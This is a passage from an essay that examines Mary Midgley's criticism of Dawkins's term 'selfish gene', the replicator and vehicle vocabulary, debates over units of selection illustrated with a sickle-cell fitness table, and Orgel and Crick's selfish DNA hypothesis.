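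Dawkins protested that he disapproved of egoism and doubted that human beings were fundamentally selfish. He also argued that the word "selfish" was safe to use of genes, because nobody could sensibly think that a gene has feelings like ours. Elephants may well have such feelings, so if he had written about a "selfish elephant", he said, he would have had to state "over and over again" which sense he meant.

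This is a sensible rule, and Dawkins had broken it. People clearly have selfish feelings, so by his own standard he had to say which sense he meant whenever he called people selfish. He did not do so when he wrote that we are born selfish, and he defined the word only a page later.

### Where the meaning changes

Midgley said that only the attribution of conscious motive allowed Dawkins to move from "genes are selfish" to "people are selfish". Written out, the inference she had in mind goes like this:

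1. Genes are selfish.
2. Genes built us.
3. Therefore we are born selfish.

In line 1, calling an allele "selfish" means that its effects promote its own copying at the expense of its rivals. In line 3, any ordinary reader will take the word to be about what people want. Line 2 doesn't connect the two meanings, since it is only about where our bodies came from. This is the fallacy of equivocation, in which an argument seems to work because a word changes meaning partway through.

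The inference also fails if "selfish" keeps the same meaning throughout. If it refers to motives, line 1 is false. If it has Dawkins's behavioural sense, line 3 still does not follow, as the example of maternal care showed.

So Midgley was right that the inference is bad but wrong to say that only attributing motive could produce it. Someone could remember Dawkins's definition perfectly and still wrongly assume that a body must be like the genes that built it. Replacing the word "selfish" would prevent the equivocation but not this second mistake.

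In 1981 Dawkins rejected the inference from selfish genes to selfish people, saying that even if genes did have a selfish emotional nature, it would not follow that human beings had one. But he defended only the passage about gangsters and never mentioned the sentence right after it, about being born selfish, which Midgley had quoted and italicized.

Dawkins also wrote that a human society based on "the gene's law of universal selfishness" would be very nasty, but that deploring something does not stop it being true. In 1983 Midgley took this as an admission about people as well as genes. Strictly, Dawkins could have meant that only the law about genes was true, but then it is hard to see what there was to deplore, since nobody is upset by one allele replacing another unless it affects how people or animals treat each other.

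On the book's last page Dawkins hopes that we might cultivate "pure, disinterested altruism", which he says has never existed before. Midgley asked what sort of altruism this could be, since he had been describing altruistic animals for two hundred pages. If he meant help that does nothing for the helper's genes, a small bird that feeds a young cuckoo already gives such help without knowing it. If he meant help from unselfish motives, he was claiming that nobody had ever acted from such motives, which is psychological egoism. Midgley concluded that he regarded all existing altruism as a sham. He need not have believed that, and his statements elsewhere suggest that he did not, but it is hard to find a reading on which his sentence is true.

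### What biology can tell us about egoism

A mother who nurses her sick child wants the child to recover, and her delight when that happens depends on her having wanted it. An egoist might say that she nursed the child for the sake of her own delight. In 1979 Midgley answered this with an old argument from Bishop Butler. All my desires are mine, and so is the pleasure of satisfying them. If that were enough to make an act selfish, every possible act would be selfish, and we would need a new word for the difference between calculating one's own advantage and ruining oneself for a friend.

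In 1983 Midgley also argued from biology that creatures that pursued only their own safety and advantage would have died out once their young needed long and demanding care. She concluded that kin selection refutes psychological egoism, and she complained that sociobiologists had hidden their central discovery under egoistic language.

This is slightly overstated, since Hamilton's arithmetic is the same whatever the helper's motives. A parent might feed its young just to stop the noise, and the allele would spread equally well. So Butler's argument against egoism is still needed, though Midgley was right that the biology doesn't support egoism.

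### Gangsters and desert travellers

Dawkins used the gangster passage to explain what we can infer from a gene's survival. If a man has prospered for years among Chicago gangsters, we can guess that he is tough, quick on the trigger and able to attract loyal friends. Our genes have survived in a competitive world, some for millions of years, so we can expect certain qualities in them too, above all "ruthless selfishness".

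Midgley instead compared genes to travellers who have each crossed a terrible desert alone. On the way they may have used up water that would have saved others. Unless they knew this, we can infer from their survival only that they were strong enough for that desert, and nothing about their characters. Since genes know nothing, she wrote that it was "monstrously irresponsible" to tell people that they are "essentially Chicago gangsters".

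Dawkins answered that the analogy was about genes, not people. His point was only that we learn something about a man from the world in which he has done well, so he could just as well have chosen someone who had risen to the top of the Church of England instead of a gangster.

Dawkins was right that Midgley had changed the subject of the analogy. But if, on his own defence, a bishop would have done as well, then "ruthless" came from his choice of example and not from the reasoning. We might infer patience or tact from a bishop's success, and nobody would go on to expect ruthlessness in genes. We can infer from an allele's survival only that its effects did not lose out to those of its rivals in the bodies and conditions in which it occurred.

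The travellers are a better comparison for genes in one way, since they harm others without knowing it. They are a worse one in that all of them could in principle have got across, whereas alleles compete for the same place on the chromosome, so one can become more common only if another becomes less common. A fairer comparison might be passengers boarding a ferry with too few seats, unable to see the queue behind them.

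### Could anyone misread "charm"?

Midgley began her 1979 article by saying that genes can no more be selfish than atoms can be jealous. Dawkins replied by comparing "selfish" to the physicists' term "charm", and asked why she had not added that particles cannot have charm.

Midgley replied that physicists can give ordinary words new meanings because the new meanings are so far from the old ones that nobody could take a statement about a quark's charm as a compliment. But many of Dawkins's remarks about selfishness make good sense in the old meaning and sound like familiar remarks about human nature. She asked whether a physicist would be wise to publish a popular book called *The Charm and Strangeness of Quarks*.

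This answer is convincing, and it yields a test that anyone can apply by reading a sentence that contains the technical word as if the word had its everyday meaning. If the result is nonsense, readers will notice that something is wrong and look for the definition, but they have no reason to look if it is something many people already believe. "We are born selfish" fails the test badly, while "a selfish oak" does rather well because most readers will stop and wonder what it could mean.

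But Midgley also argued that a technical sense should be a narrower version of the ordinary one, and that the biologists' "selfish" falls "right outside" the ordinary meaning. That is not quite true, and it does not fit well with what she says about "charm". Selfish people typically gain at someone else's expense, and the biologists keep that part of the meaning but drop the motive. Readers slip from one meaning to the other because the two overlap. If the meanings had nothing in common, "selfish" would be as harmless as "charm".

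### Rules for borrowed words

Midgley suggested that biologists replace "selfish" with "self-preserving", "self-replicating", "self-perpetuating" or "competitive". Unlike most of these, Dawkins's word implies a comparison between an allele and its rivals. The comparison matters because an allele can replicate successfully and still lose to its rivals, as the neglect allele did in the example of maternal care. "Self-preserving" is also inaccurate for a reason Midgley herself had given in 1979, which is that a gene can preserve only likenesses of itself.

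"Competitive" keeps the comparison and is probably the best of the four, although Midgley had also complained in 1979 that speaking of competition in nature immediately suggests a contentious motive. Still, "competitive genes" would have been much less likely to make anyone think that people are born selfish, since we say that companies and seedlings compete without usually drawing conclusions about their morals.

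She accepted that biologists already used "selfish" and were not going to stop because she asked them to. For such cases she listed precautions that, she said, careful writers normally take with a word borrowed from everyday speech. It is not enough to define the word and repeat the definition now and then, because habit is too strong. The writer should also:

- avoid emotive uses, and avoid pairing the word with others that fix the everyday sense, such as "ruthless";
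- take special care before giving the definition;
- keep adding near-synonyms that pull the meaning the other way;
- choose examples that nobody could mistake for the everyday sense;
- keep the word out of purple passages and, above all, out of the title.

*The Selfish Gene* does poorly on this list. It uses "ruthless selfishness" on page 2 and "born selfish" on page 3, but doesn't define "selfish" until page 4. Readers see the word in the title, then in phrases that suggest its everyday meaning, and only then learn that it has nothing to do with motives. The oak tree example, which illustrates the definition so well, comes from Dawkins's 1981 reply.

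Midgley went further and said that biologists cannot effectively use this vocabulary about human beings at all, because the everyday meaning of "selfish" is bound to return when the subject is people. This is plausible as a prediction about most readers, but too strong as a general rule. A biologist can write that an allele makes human parents more likely to give up food for their children, and that the allele is "selfish" only in the sense that it spreads by this means. That sentence is clumsy but hard to misunderstand. Midgley showed that when biologists write about people, they have to explain the word in the same sentence and cannot rely on a definition given twenty pages earlier.

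She also guessed at why biologists had chosen such a misleading word. It seemed to her more plausible, and more polite, to suppose that they leaned towards egoism than that they were merely clumsy. She gave little evidence for this. Hamilton and Dawkins were both trying to explain behaviour that looked unselfish, and "selfish" was the obvious opposite.

### Fatalism

Someone who believes that genes make us selfish may also believe that it is useless to try to be otherwise. This worried Midgley as much as egoism did. In 1979 she wrote that people enjoy fatalism because it gives them excuses, and that they find it more appealing when the powers supposedly in control are nastier.

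In 1983 Midgley illustrated the danger with a story from the historian Richard Hofstadter. Edward Youmans, the American populariser of Herbert Spencer's ideas about the survival of the fittest, was denouncing political corruption in New York when the reformer Henry George asked him what he was going to do about it. "Nothing", said Youmans. He explained that it was all a matter of evolution, and that people might evolve beyond it in four or five thousand years.

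Youmans had confused determinism, the view that everything that happens has causes, with fatalism, the view that things will turn out the same whatever we do. Determinism allows our own efforts to be among those causes. Even if genes influence how generous people are, upbringing, laws and a person's own resolve may influence it too. Population genetics would therefore have given Youmans no reason not to campaign against corruption.

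Dawkins was not a fatalist, since he ends his book by telling readers that they can rebel. Midgley objected that if genes have "ultimate power over behaviour", as Dawkins wrote, there is no "we" left to rebel against them. Appealing to culture did not solve the problem, because Dawkins treated ideas and customs as made up of "memes", units that spread by imitation and are as selfish as genes. He made the problem worse in 1981 by insisting that we are literally "programmed".

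The puzzle goes away if we drop the word "ultimate". Genes influence how brains grow, and people use those brains to form plans, some of which do nothing for the genes. A couple can decide to use contraception even if every part of them developed under the influence of genes. So Dawkins could keep both the biology and his claim that we can rebel against our genes, but only by giving up the picture of genes as masters, which had made the rebellion sound heroic.

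Mackie, who was on Dawkins's side, had his own doubts about the rebellion. He pointed out that the human race cannot act as a single agent with foresight. He cited Arrow's theorem, a result about voting which implies that even a small group of rational people may be unable to form a consistent set of preferences. He added that people who turn against some memes will be guided by other memes.

By 1983 Dawkins had published *The Extended Phenotype*, with a chapter on genetic determinism that Midgley called admirable. She said he explained the difference between determinism and fatalism there and argued that genetic determinism is no worse than the sociological kind. She still thought *The Selfish Gene* would leave an ordinary reader feeling helpless. She was especially troubled that people might learn to distrust their own affections, as if love for a child were a device that some alien power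 had installed. That conclusion would be as mistaken as Youmans's, because parents' love for their children is real and their own even if natural selection explains it.

### The apology and what came later

Midgley opened her 1983 paper by apologising for the impatient tone of her earlier article. "One should not lose one's temper", she wrote, because doing so makes for confused argument. She also regretted not having praised the half of Dawkins's book that she now credited to Dr Jekyll, the honest expounder of biology. She attributed the other half to Mr Hyde, the poet and moralist. She said her basic objections remained.

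Some of Midgley's arguments had changed. In 1979 she had claimed that Dawkins was an egoist and that his theory collapsed without personified genes. In 1983 she was prepared to believe that the egoistic readings came as a complete surprise to him, at least as Dr Jekyll. She now argued mainly that "selfish" was a bad choice of word, that it encouraged an old and harmful misunderstanding of Darwin, and that it sometimes misled the biologists who used it. This is a much better case, because it can hold even if Dawkins is not an egoist and most of the biology is correct. But it depends partly on how people understand the book when they read it, which neither side had investigated. Dawkins had said that his many lay readers seemed to have little trouble with the definition, and Midgley was sure that they did.

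Midgley continued her criticism in a 2009 *Guardian* piece, included in the reading list of RE:ONLINE's *Saving Darwin from Dawkins*. According to its heading, Dawkins had gone further than Hobbes and "ended up ludicrously wrong". Her book *The Solitary Self: Darwin and the Selfish Gene* followed in 2010. Comfort's 2026 complaint about traits that seem "hard-wired into people" resembles Midgley's earlier complaint about fatalism.

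In his 2006 introduction to the thirtieth-anniversary edition of *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins addressed the sentence he had passed over in 1981. He admitted that "born selfish" was misleading and asked readers to mentally delete the sentence. He kept the title, though he could see how people misunderstood it, and advised readers to stress "gene" instead of "selfish". He thought *The Immortal Gene* might have been a better title.

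Dawkins said that when he wrote *The Selfish Gene* he had not yet clearly separated the genes that get copied from the organisms that carry them, and that he began to do so only in 1978. He did not say, as Midgley did, that the everyday meaning of "selfish" had returned. On his account, the remedy was a better pair of terms for genes and bodies, and "selfish" could stay.

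## Replicators and vehicles: do the technical terms remove the problem?

Dawkins introduced the terms "replicator", for genes and anything else that gets copied, and "vehicle", for the bodies that carry them. The phrase "selfish gene" had confused what natural selection preserves with what lives, breeds and dies. Using separate words should at least stop people arguing as if genes and organisms were rival answers to the same question. It is less clear whether the new terms also remove the suggestion that genes have aims, because the word "vehicle" implies a driver.

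### Why "replicator" replaced "gene"

Biologists have never agreed on a definition of "gene". After molecular biology showed in the 1950s that genes were not the indivisible beads on a string that geneticists had pictured, Seymour Benzer proposed three words instead. A "muton" was the smallest unit that can mutate, a "recon" the smallest that can recombine, and a "cistron", roughly, the unit that codes for one protein. Dawkins pointed out in 1981 that Benzer's purposes were all molecular. Biologists who say that an adaptation is "for the good of" something need a word for the unit that benefits, which Dawkins called the *optimon*. In *The Selfish Gene* he had followed Williams in calling it the "gene", but he now preferred the more general "replicator" because "gene" had caused confusion.

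An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* gives another reason for the change. Units larger than a single gene might also get copied, and Dawkins did not want to rule this out by definition.

In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), Dawkins defined a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". His examples were a DNA molecule and a sheet of paper that someone photocopies. Computer files qualify too, including those that store trained neural networks.

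*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, sets out two distinctions Dawkins used to narrow this very broad class. An *active* replicator influences how likely it is to be copied, whereas a *passive* one, such as a stretch of DNA that the cell never reads, does not. A photocopied page is active if people copy it because of what is written on it. A *germ-line* replicator could have an endless line of descendants, and a *dead-end* replicator could not. The DNA in a liver cell is copied when the cell divides, but all those copies are lost when the body dies. The DNA in an egg may have descendants a million years later. Dawkins's candidate for the optimon is the active germ-line replicator.

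*The Selfish Gene* lists three properties that make a replicator successful: longevity, fecundity (how often it is copied) and copying-fidelity (how accurately it is copied). There can be trade-offs between them. For example, suppose two kinds of molecule, X and Y, each break up after a day. X leaves 3 copies, of which 60% are accurate, so it has 1.8 accurate copies on average. Y leaves 2 copies, of which 95% are accurate, so it has 1.9. If nothing limits their numbers, after ten days a single X will have about 357 accurate descendants and a single Y about 613. But if X molecules lasted two days and produced copies at the same rate on both, X would easily overtake Y.

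Since a gene lasts only as a copied sequence, its longevity depends on its fecundity and fidelity.

Organisms aren't copied faithfully enough to be replicators. A sexual animal passes on only half its genes, in a new combination. A stick insect that reproduces without sex has daughters that closely resemble her, but she still fails Dawkins's test, which is whether a change in the thing gets copied as well. If she loses a leg, her daughters still hatch with six. Her genome passes the test, because if the DNA in one of her eggs mutates, the daughter that hatches from it inherits the mutation and can pass it on to her own descendants. The philosopher David Hull was less strict and allowed that asexual organisms could be replicators.

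### Vehicles and interactors

A vehicle is a fairly discrete unit, usually an organism, that houses replicators and affects how much they get copied. Dawkins had a good reason for wanting a word more general than "organism", since a group might also be a vehicle. Suppose that alarm calls spread among monkeys, either because the callers' relatives survived or because groups of callers outlasted other groups. In both cases, some allele has become more common. The organism and the group are rival candidates for the role of vehicle, while the gene is a replicator. Biologists used to treat genes, organisms and groups as levels of one hierarchy and ask at which level selection acts. Once the two roles are separated, a biologist can accept both gene selection and group selection without contradiction.

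Using the word also means having to explain why organisms exist. In a later chapter of *The Selfish Gene*, excerpted on the quotations page *selfish gene summary* (2018), Dawkins again compares genes to rowers. A coach tries out rowers in different crews and keeps those whose boats tend to win. Some rowers speak only English and others only German, and crews that can't talk to each other row badly. If most of the rowers speak English at the start, the coach will end up with English speakers, even though he selects rowers individually. In the same way, alleles that work well together become common in each other's presence.

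Dawkins suggests that this "ganging up" eventually produced cells and then many-celled bodies, and that vehicles with a bottleneck in their life cycle did especially well. The bottleneck in an animal's life is the fertilised egg. Because the whole body grows from one cell, nearly all its cells carry the same genes, and those genes normally reach the next generation by the same route, through the body's eggs or sperm. An allele that helps the body to breed therefore usually helps the body's other alleles.

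None of this requires a driver, but Dawkins's description of vehicles introduces one. In 1982 he wrote that we can regard a vehicle as "a machine programmed to preserve and propagate the replicators which ride inside it". Midgley objected in 1983 that scientists usually speak of mechanisms when they describe how a part serves a whole, as a heart serves an animal, where the purpose is the animal's survival. She argued that Dawkins had reversed this, so that genes, which are parts, use their wholes "like people buying cars". People are only contingently related to their cars, since they exist before they buy them and can go on living after they sell them.

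The comparison is better than Midgley allowed in one respect, because a lineage of copies does outlast each body it passes through, much as a driver outlasts a series of cars. But it misrepresents control. A driver chooses an existing car and steers it, whereas an allele influences how a body develops, along with thousands of other alleles and the environment, and does not direct the animal's actions from moment to moment.

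Dawkins called bodies "survival machines" because they tend to have the features that got their genes copied in the past. Bodies do tend to have these features, at least where selection was strong enough to matter, but that is no reason to think the genes inside them are agents.

Hull offered the term *interactor*, which avoids the picture. An interactor is an entity that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, in a way that causes some replicators to be copied more than others. In the maternal-care example, the guarding mother is an interactor because the care allele gains or loses copies depending on whether she drives off a predator.

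Unlike a vehicle, an interactor does not have to house replicators, so a gene can itself be an interactor if it directly affects its own copying inside the cell. A vehicle is also subordinate to its replicators by definition, while Hull gave interactors and replicators equal standing in a single process. In his account, selection happens when the success or failure of interactors causes the associated replicators to spread or disappear. Hull later complained that "vehicle" suggests agents who ride around in organisms and steer them.

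Hull also added a third term, "lineage", for what actually changes over the generations. Midgley took Hull's additions as a sign that replicators alone could not explain everything Dawkins wanted them to. Hull had praised Dawkins by comparing him to Molière's Monsieur Jourdain, who is surprised to learn that he has been speaking prose all his life. In Hull's comparison, Dawkins had committed an act of metaphysics without noticing. Midgley replied that such an act is easy to commit but its consequences are hard to escape.

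Dawkins was less attached to vehicles than his critics supposed. He wrote in 1994 that he had coined the word "not to praise it but to bury it". *The Extended Phenotype* argues that a gene's effects can extend beyond the body that carries it. An allele that leads beavers to build better dams can spread because of the dams, though a dam contains no beaver genes. A reed warbler that feeds a young cuckoo helps to propagate the cuckoo's genes and carries none of them. In the theory, an allele's effects matter because they change its frequency, whether or not they all occur in one body.

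### Agency in the new vocabulary

"Interactor" suggests the least agency, because interaction goes both ways and even a pebble interacts with a stream. "Replicator" suggests more, because its ending implies something that does the copying. The current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* describes replicators as things that self-replicate. Dawkins's 1982 definition requires only that copies be made, so it includes DNA copied by enzymes and a page copied by a photocopier. An active replicator affects its chances of being copied, but even a restaurant menu can do that if customers like it enough to take copies home.

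Replacing "gene" with "replicator" does little if the other words stay the same. *The Selfish Gene* already contained the phrase "tyranny of the selfish replicators", which Midgley listed among its misleading expressions. Dawkins recommends "replicator" over "gene" in his 1981 paper, but he ends it by quoting, with evident satisfaction, the psychologist Christopher Evans. Evans had written that Dawkins showed all animal life to be prostituted to the "blind purposiveness" of virus-like substances. Dawkins corrected Midgley for supposing that he gave genes emotions, but he did not object to "purposiveness" from Evans, an admirer who had arguably made a similar mistake.

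The technical terms help most with questions about units. In Hull's terms, "genes build bodies to carry them around" becomes "replicators influence how interactors develop, and what happens to the interactors changes how often the replicators get copied". The second version is duller but more accurate, though it doesn't settle whether replicators cause that change in copying in a sense strong enough to justify the gene's-eye view. Several critics doubted that they do.

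### Can selection "see" genes?

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould wrote in 1977 that however much power Dawkins gave to genes, he could not give them "direct visibility to natural selection". Selection, Gould argued, has to act through bodies. Dawkins answered that he could not imagine what it would mean for genes to be directly visible. Genes obviously work through bodies, he said, which was why most of his book was about how bodies behave. Selection favours a gene over its alleles because of the gene's effects on bodies.

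Gould's objection to agential language about genes oddly rests on agential language about selection, which neither sees nor picks. Put literally, he claimed that a difference between alleles changes their frequencies only by affecting bodies. Dawkins agreed, and he quoted a passage in which Gould had written that organisms struggle to increase the representation of their genes at the expense of their fellows. The two men were close on what gets counted, but Gould wanted to give the organism the central role.

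The claim also has exceptions, since some genes gain copies through what they do inside cells, before the body's success has any effect. But it holds for familiar cases such as maternal care.

Robert Brandon, a philosopher of biology, made Gould's thought more precise in 1982. Suppose we know exactly how a mother guards her young. Learning which allele she has tells us nothing further about how many will survive. The reverse does not hold. If we know that she has the care allele, it still helps to learn that she is lame and cannot chase off predators. In symbols, with *n* for the number of surviving young,

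*P*(*n* | behaviour and allele) = *P*(*n* | behaviour), but *P*(*n* | behaviour and allele) ≠ *P*(*n* | allele).

Philosophers say that the mother's behaviour "screens off" the allele. This is a good reason to call her behaviour the nearer cause of her success, but it does not show that the allele is not a cause. A bullet wound screens off the pulling of the trigger in the same way, since a doctor who has examined the wound can predict the outcome without knowing who fired, but pulling the trigger is still a cause of that outcome. Gould was right that organisms do the interacting, but Dawkins never needed to deny it.

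### When an allele's fitness is only bookkeeping

The philosopher Elliott Sober and the geneticist Richard Lewontin raised a more serious objection in *Artifact, Cause and Genic Selection* (1982). They were responding to the argument that, because we can always represent evolution by natural selection by assigning a fitness to each allele, it is simpler to suppose that all selection is for or against single genes. Sober and Lewontin replied that a number can describe the result of a process without representing anything that caused it.

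In their best examples, animals with two different alleles do better than those with two of the same. The sickle-cell allele is a real example. Where malaria is common, one copy gives people some protection against it, but two copies cause a severe blood disease. Suppose, for illustration, that A is the ordinary allele, a is the sickle-cell allele, and the genotypes AA, Aa and aa have chances of 0.9, 1 and 0.2 of surviving to breed.

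If *p* is the frequency of A and mating is random, a copy of A finds itself paired with another A with probability *p* and with an a otherwise. We get each allele's fitness by averaging over its partners:

- fitness of A = 0.9*p* + 1(1 − *p*)
- fitness of a = 1*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*)

When the alleles are equally common, A has a fitness of 0.95 and a has 0.6, so A spreads. When A makes up 99% of the total, A has about 0.90 and a about 0.99, so a spreads. The two are equal when *p* is eight ninths, and then both come to 0.911. At that frequency, 8,100 newborns would look like this:

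| Genotype | Newborns | Chance of surviving | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 6,400 | 0.9 | 5,760 |
| Aa | 1,600 | 1 | 1,600 |
| aa | 100 | 0.2 | 20 |

The newborns have 14,400 copies of A and 1,800 of a. The survivors have 13,120 and 1,640, which is the same ratio of eight to one. Between the two counts, 720 animals have died, 640 of them AA and 80 aa, and every Aa animal has lived. This selection among genotypes holds the allele frequencies in place. The two alleles have equal fitness, so anyone who looked only at allele fitnesses might conclude that no selection was going on.

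We also can't work backwards from 0.911 to the table. If all three genotypes had a survival chance of 0.911, the allele fitnesses would still be 0.911, but there would be no selection. So the averages don't contain the information that explains the deaths.

Sober and Lewontin also doubted that an allele of this kind has any single effect on survival. Replacing one *A* with *a* in an *AA* animal raises its chance of surviving from 0.9 to 1, but replacing the other *A* as well lowers it from 1 to 0.2. An agential description makes this easy to miss. The sentence "*a* protects its bearers from malaria so as to spread" fits the 1,600 animals with one copy of *a* (the middle row of the table) but is wrong about the 100 with two copies (the last row).

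### Two accounts of the same deaths

The philosophers Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher defended Dawkins in their 1988 paper *The Return of the Gene*. They agreed that a single average can hide what is going on, and proposed treating the allele on the partner chromosome as part of a gene's environment. When the partner is *A*, a copy of *a* has a fitness of 1 and a copy of *A* has a fitness of 0.9. When the partner is *a*, a copy of *a* has a fitness of 0.2 and a copy of *A* has a fitness of 1. Each allele then has a definite effect in each environment, and selection favours whichever allele differs from its partner.

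They had a good answer to the complaint that a gene's effect changes with the context, which is that organisms' fitness depends on context too. In the grooming example, a grudger does worse than a cheat when only 10% of the birds are grudgers and better when 20% are, but nobody concludes that the grudger's behaviour has no effect on its success. If a bird's companions can be part of its environment, it is hard to see why a gene's companions can't be part of its environment too.

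Sterelny and Kitcher defended *pluralism* about the units of selection. They concluded that a gene-level account and an organism-level account of the same process can both be fully adequate, and that no further fact makes one of them the true account of what selection acts on. Dawkins had moved some way towards this position in *The Extended Phenotype*, which opens by comparing the two views to a drawing of a cube that can be seen as facing either of two ways. Midgley welcomed the concession, though she thought that for most of the book he was still trying to establish the gene-level view as the correct one.

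Critics of pluralism reply that the gene-level account takes all its information from organisms. "The fitness of A in the environment of A" is 0.9 because AA animals have a 0.9 chance of surviving, which a biologist would learn by watching animals. The objection has some merit, since the repaired account contains the same information as the table only because it repeats the table's entries under new headings.

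The gene-level account takes its evidence from organisms, but that does not make it false. Suppose somebody gets rid of malaria, and AA animals now survive as well as Aa ones. The organism-level account predicts that aa animals will go on dying and a will become rarer. The gene-level account predicts the same, since a no longer gains anything from being paired with A and still does badly when paired with another a. From either account we can work out which change would have which result, and this is a large part of what we want from a causal explanation. We cannot work it out from the figure of 0.911 alone. Sober and Lewontin were therefore right about average fitness, but their example does not rule out gene-level explanation once we describe the gene's surroundings properly.

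That supports the gene's-eye view but fits less well with the image of the gene as an agent. An agent would ordinarily keep the same aim across situations, whereas all that stays constant here is which effects the gene has alongside which other genes.

### Genes as one resource among several

A broader objection comes from developmental systems theory, which Susan Oyama, Paul Griffiths and Russell Gray did most to develop. Besides genes, an animal needs the contents of the egg, a suitable temperature, often a nest and parents, and sometimes a song to copy or bacteria to digest its food. Many of these recur reliably in every generation. The theory's supporters regard genes as one developmental resource among several, and deny that genes alone contain a program that everything else merely supports. In their view, the unit that evolves is the whole life cycle, together with the resources that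 rebuild it.

Midgley had asked a similar question in 1983. She wanted to know why genes should be picked out from the rest of the process if everything in an organism has causes, since genes also take shape under outside influences. She allowed that genes might be especially useful in explanations, but thought this a rather small claim compared with saying that they have "ultimate power".

Dawkins's own account of "a gene for reading" helps show what the critics mean. In his imaginary tribe, everyone has access to schools but only a few people have the allele needed for reading, so the allele accounts for who can read. If everyone had the allele but only some families had a school, schooling would account for the difference, and by the same reasoning we could speak of "a school for reading". Neither the allele nor the school produces a reader alone, and which one we name depends on which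 one varies.

The biologist Patrick Bateson joked about this kind of symmetry, suggesting that if a bird is a gene's way of making another gene, it might equally be a nest's way of making another nest. Dawkins replied with the test he had used on the stick insect. If a bird happens to weave a pine needle into a nest normally made of grass, her offspring's nests will not contain pine needles as a result, because changes in nests are not copied the way changes in genes are.

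This answers Bateson, but some things other than genes pass the test. Suppose an insect lays her eggs on whatever kind of plant she hatched on. If she once lays on the wrong kind, her daughters will hatch on it and lay on it too, and so will their daughters, with no change in their DNA. Dawkins could accept the plant habit as a replicator, because he had made the definition broad enough for such cases, but he could not then say that only genes carry evolutionary change from one generation to the next. Biologists have to find out by observation how often other things do so, and for how long. There is a strong case for treating genes as special if genetic differences usually last for thousands of generations and other inherited differences usually fade within a few.

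Another challenge is that selection may not need replicators at all. The current Stanford entry on replication notes that Dawkins thought them indispensable, but that other accounts of natural selection require only reproduction. Suppose a breeder mates animals that are 10 cm taller than the population average, and their offspring are on average 4 cm taller than it. The population has responded to selection, though no offspring is a copy of either parent. The example does not refute Dawkins's account of real animals, because copied genes account for most such resemblance in them. But it does show that "like tends to produce like" is a weaker condition than copying and could be enough for selection. Wilkins, Stanyon and Musgrave argue, particularly about the earliest stages of life, that Darwinian evolution can occur without any division of labour between replicators and interactors.

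### Words and causes

Some of these disputes would end if everyone used the same vocabulary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* reports Brandon's proposal that biologists use "units of selection" for the question about replicators and "levels of selection" for the question about interactors. "Is it the gene or the organism?" then becomes two questions. Midgley had reached much the same view by a different route, when she wrote that both are "selected" in slightly different senses and wondered why anyone expected a single unit. Shared vocabulary would also largely resolve Gould's objection. It would largely resolve the quarrel about vehicles too, since no observation could show that bodies are vehicles for genes and not simply organisms with inherited features.

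Whether a trait spread through the success of individuals or of groups is a question about causes, so renaming things will not answer it. In the case of monkeys that call, we would have to find out whether callers did better than silent monkeys in the same group, and whether groups with more callers did better than other groups. Even then, we may be able to describe the result in more than one way, because kin selection and multilevel selection are mathematically equivalent in most cases. How much animals inherit by routes other than DNA is also a causal question.

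The argument over bookkeeping is partly empirical and partly philosophical. Breeding experiments could test the causal claim that allele a raises survival when paired with A and lowers it when paired with another a. Even if both sides accept that claim and every number in the table, pluralists and their critics can still disagree about what deserves to be called *the* cause of selection. That is a real philosophical disagreement, but no count of alleles or animals could settle it, and a biologist can predict what will happen to a population without taking a side.

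## Genes that spread at the organism's expense

In the maternal care example, the care allele gains copies because guarded young survive. Other stretches of DNA gain copies without helping the animal that carries them, and some also make it less fertile. Biologists call these *selfish genetic elements*. They are the exceptions to Gould's claim that selection has to act through bodies. They also give "selfish gene" a narrower sense than Dawkins's, which covers any allele that has spread through its own effects, including one that makes mothers devoted.

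### Selfish DNA

In April 1980 *Nature* printed two papers on a puzzle about the amount of DNA in cells. Some lilies and salamanders have up to 20 times as much DNA as humans, but a salamander seemed unlikely to need 20 times as many kinds of gene. In *Selfish DNA*, Orgel and Crick (1980) assumed that much of the DNA in higher organisms was "little better than junk" and proposed that most of it had spread by making additional copies of itself within the genome. In its purest form, selfish DNA does this and makes no specific contribution to the organism's body or behaviour. They compared it to a parasite that does its host little harm, and noted that Dawkins had already sketched the idea in *The Selfish Gene*.

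Orgel and Crick also had to explain why selection does not remove such DNA, since cells use energy to copy it. They imagined a genome of a billion base pairs (the "letters" of DNA) that acquires a useless stretch of 1,000. If the loss of fitness is proportional to the added length, fitness falls by one part in a million, and selection takes several million generations to remove the stretch. If the stretch meanwhile makes one extra copy of itself every 10,000 generations, it multiplies a hundred times faster than selection removes it. The burden becomes serious only when there is about as much useless DNA as useful DNA, and organisms with less of it then do better. Orgel and Crick therefore expected a shifting balance between spread within genomes and selection among organisms.

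In the other paper, Ford Doolittle and Carmen Sapienza made a more general point about explanation. They argued that cells are themselves environments in which DNA can replicate, mutate and evolve. If a mutation helps a sequence survive inside cells without affecting the organism, what they called "non-phenotypic selection" will preserve it. Once biologists have shown that a sequence has evolved such a way of surviving, they don't need to find a benefit to the organism to explain why the sequence exists. White (2012) reproduces the paper's central paragraph in *Quote of the day*.

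Orgel and Crick's claim is about history, and it could be wrong about much of the DNA. Doolittle and Sapienza state a condition under which we can stop looking for a benefit, but someone has to show that the condition holds, and not knowing what a sequence does is not enough. Orgel and Crick were similarly cautious. They expected organisms to find uses for some of this DNA, such as switches that control several genes together, but they thought it would be folly to hunt obsessively for a function in every piece, since DNA can persist without benefiting its host, as parasites do.

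In December 1980, Orgel, Crick and Sapienza published a follow-up with the same main title, *Selfish DNA*. They admitted that the word "selfish" had caused difficulties and suggested "parasitic DNA" instead. They also relaxed the definition to allow small effects on the organism, good or bad, and proposed a test for repeated sequences. A sequence is parasitic if it is common mainly because it spreads efficiently within genomes, and useful, or "symbiotic", if it is common mainly because animals with repeated copies reproduce well. They accepted that the border between the two might not be sharp.

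### Elements that copy themselves

The clearest examples are *transposable elements*, stretches of DNA that can move or copy themselves to new places in the genome. Some produce an RNA copy, which an enzyme turns back into DNA and inserts elsewhere, while the original stays in place. The extra copy can make the element more likely to be inherited. A parent with one copy of an element passes it to half its young. If the element makes a second copy on a different pair of chromosomes, three quarters of the young inherit at least one.

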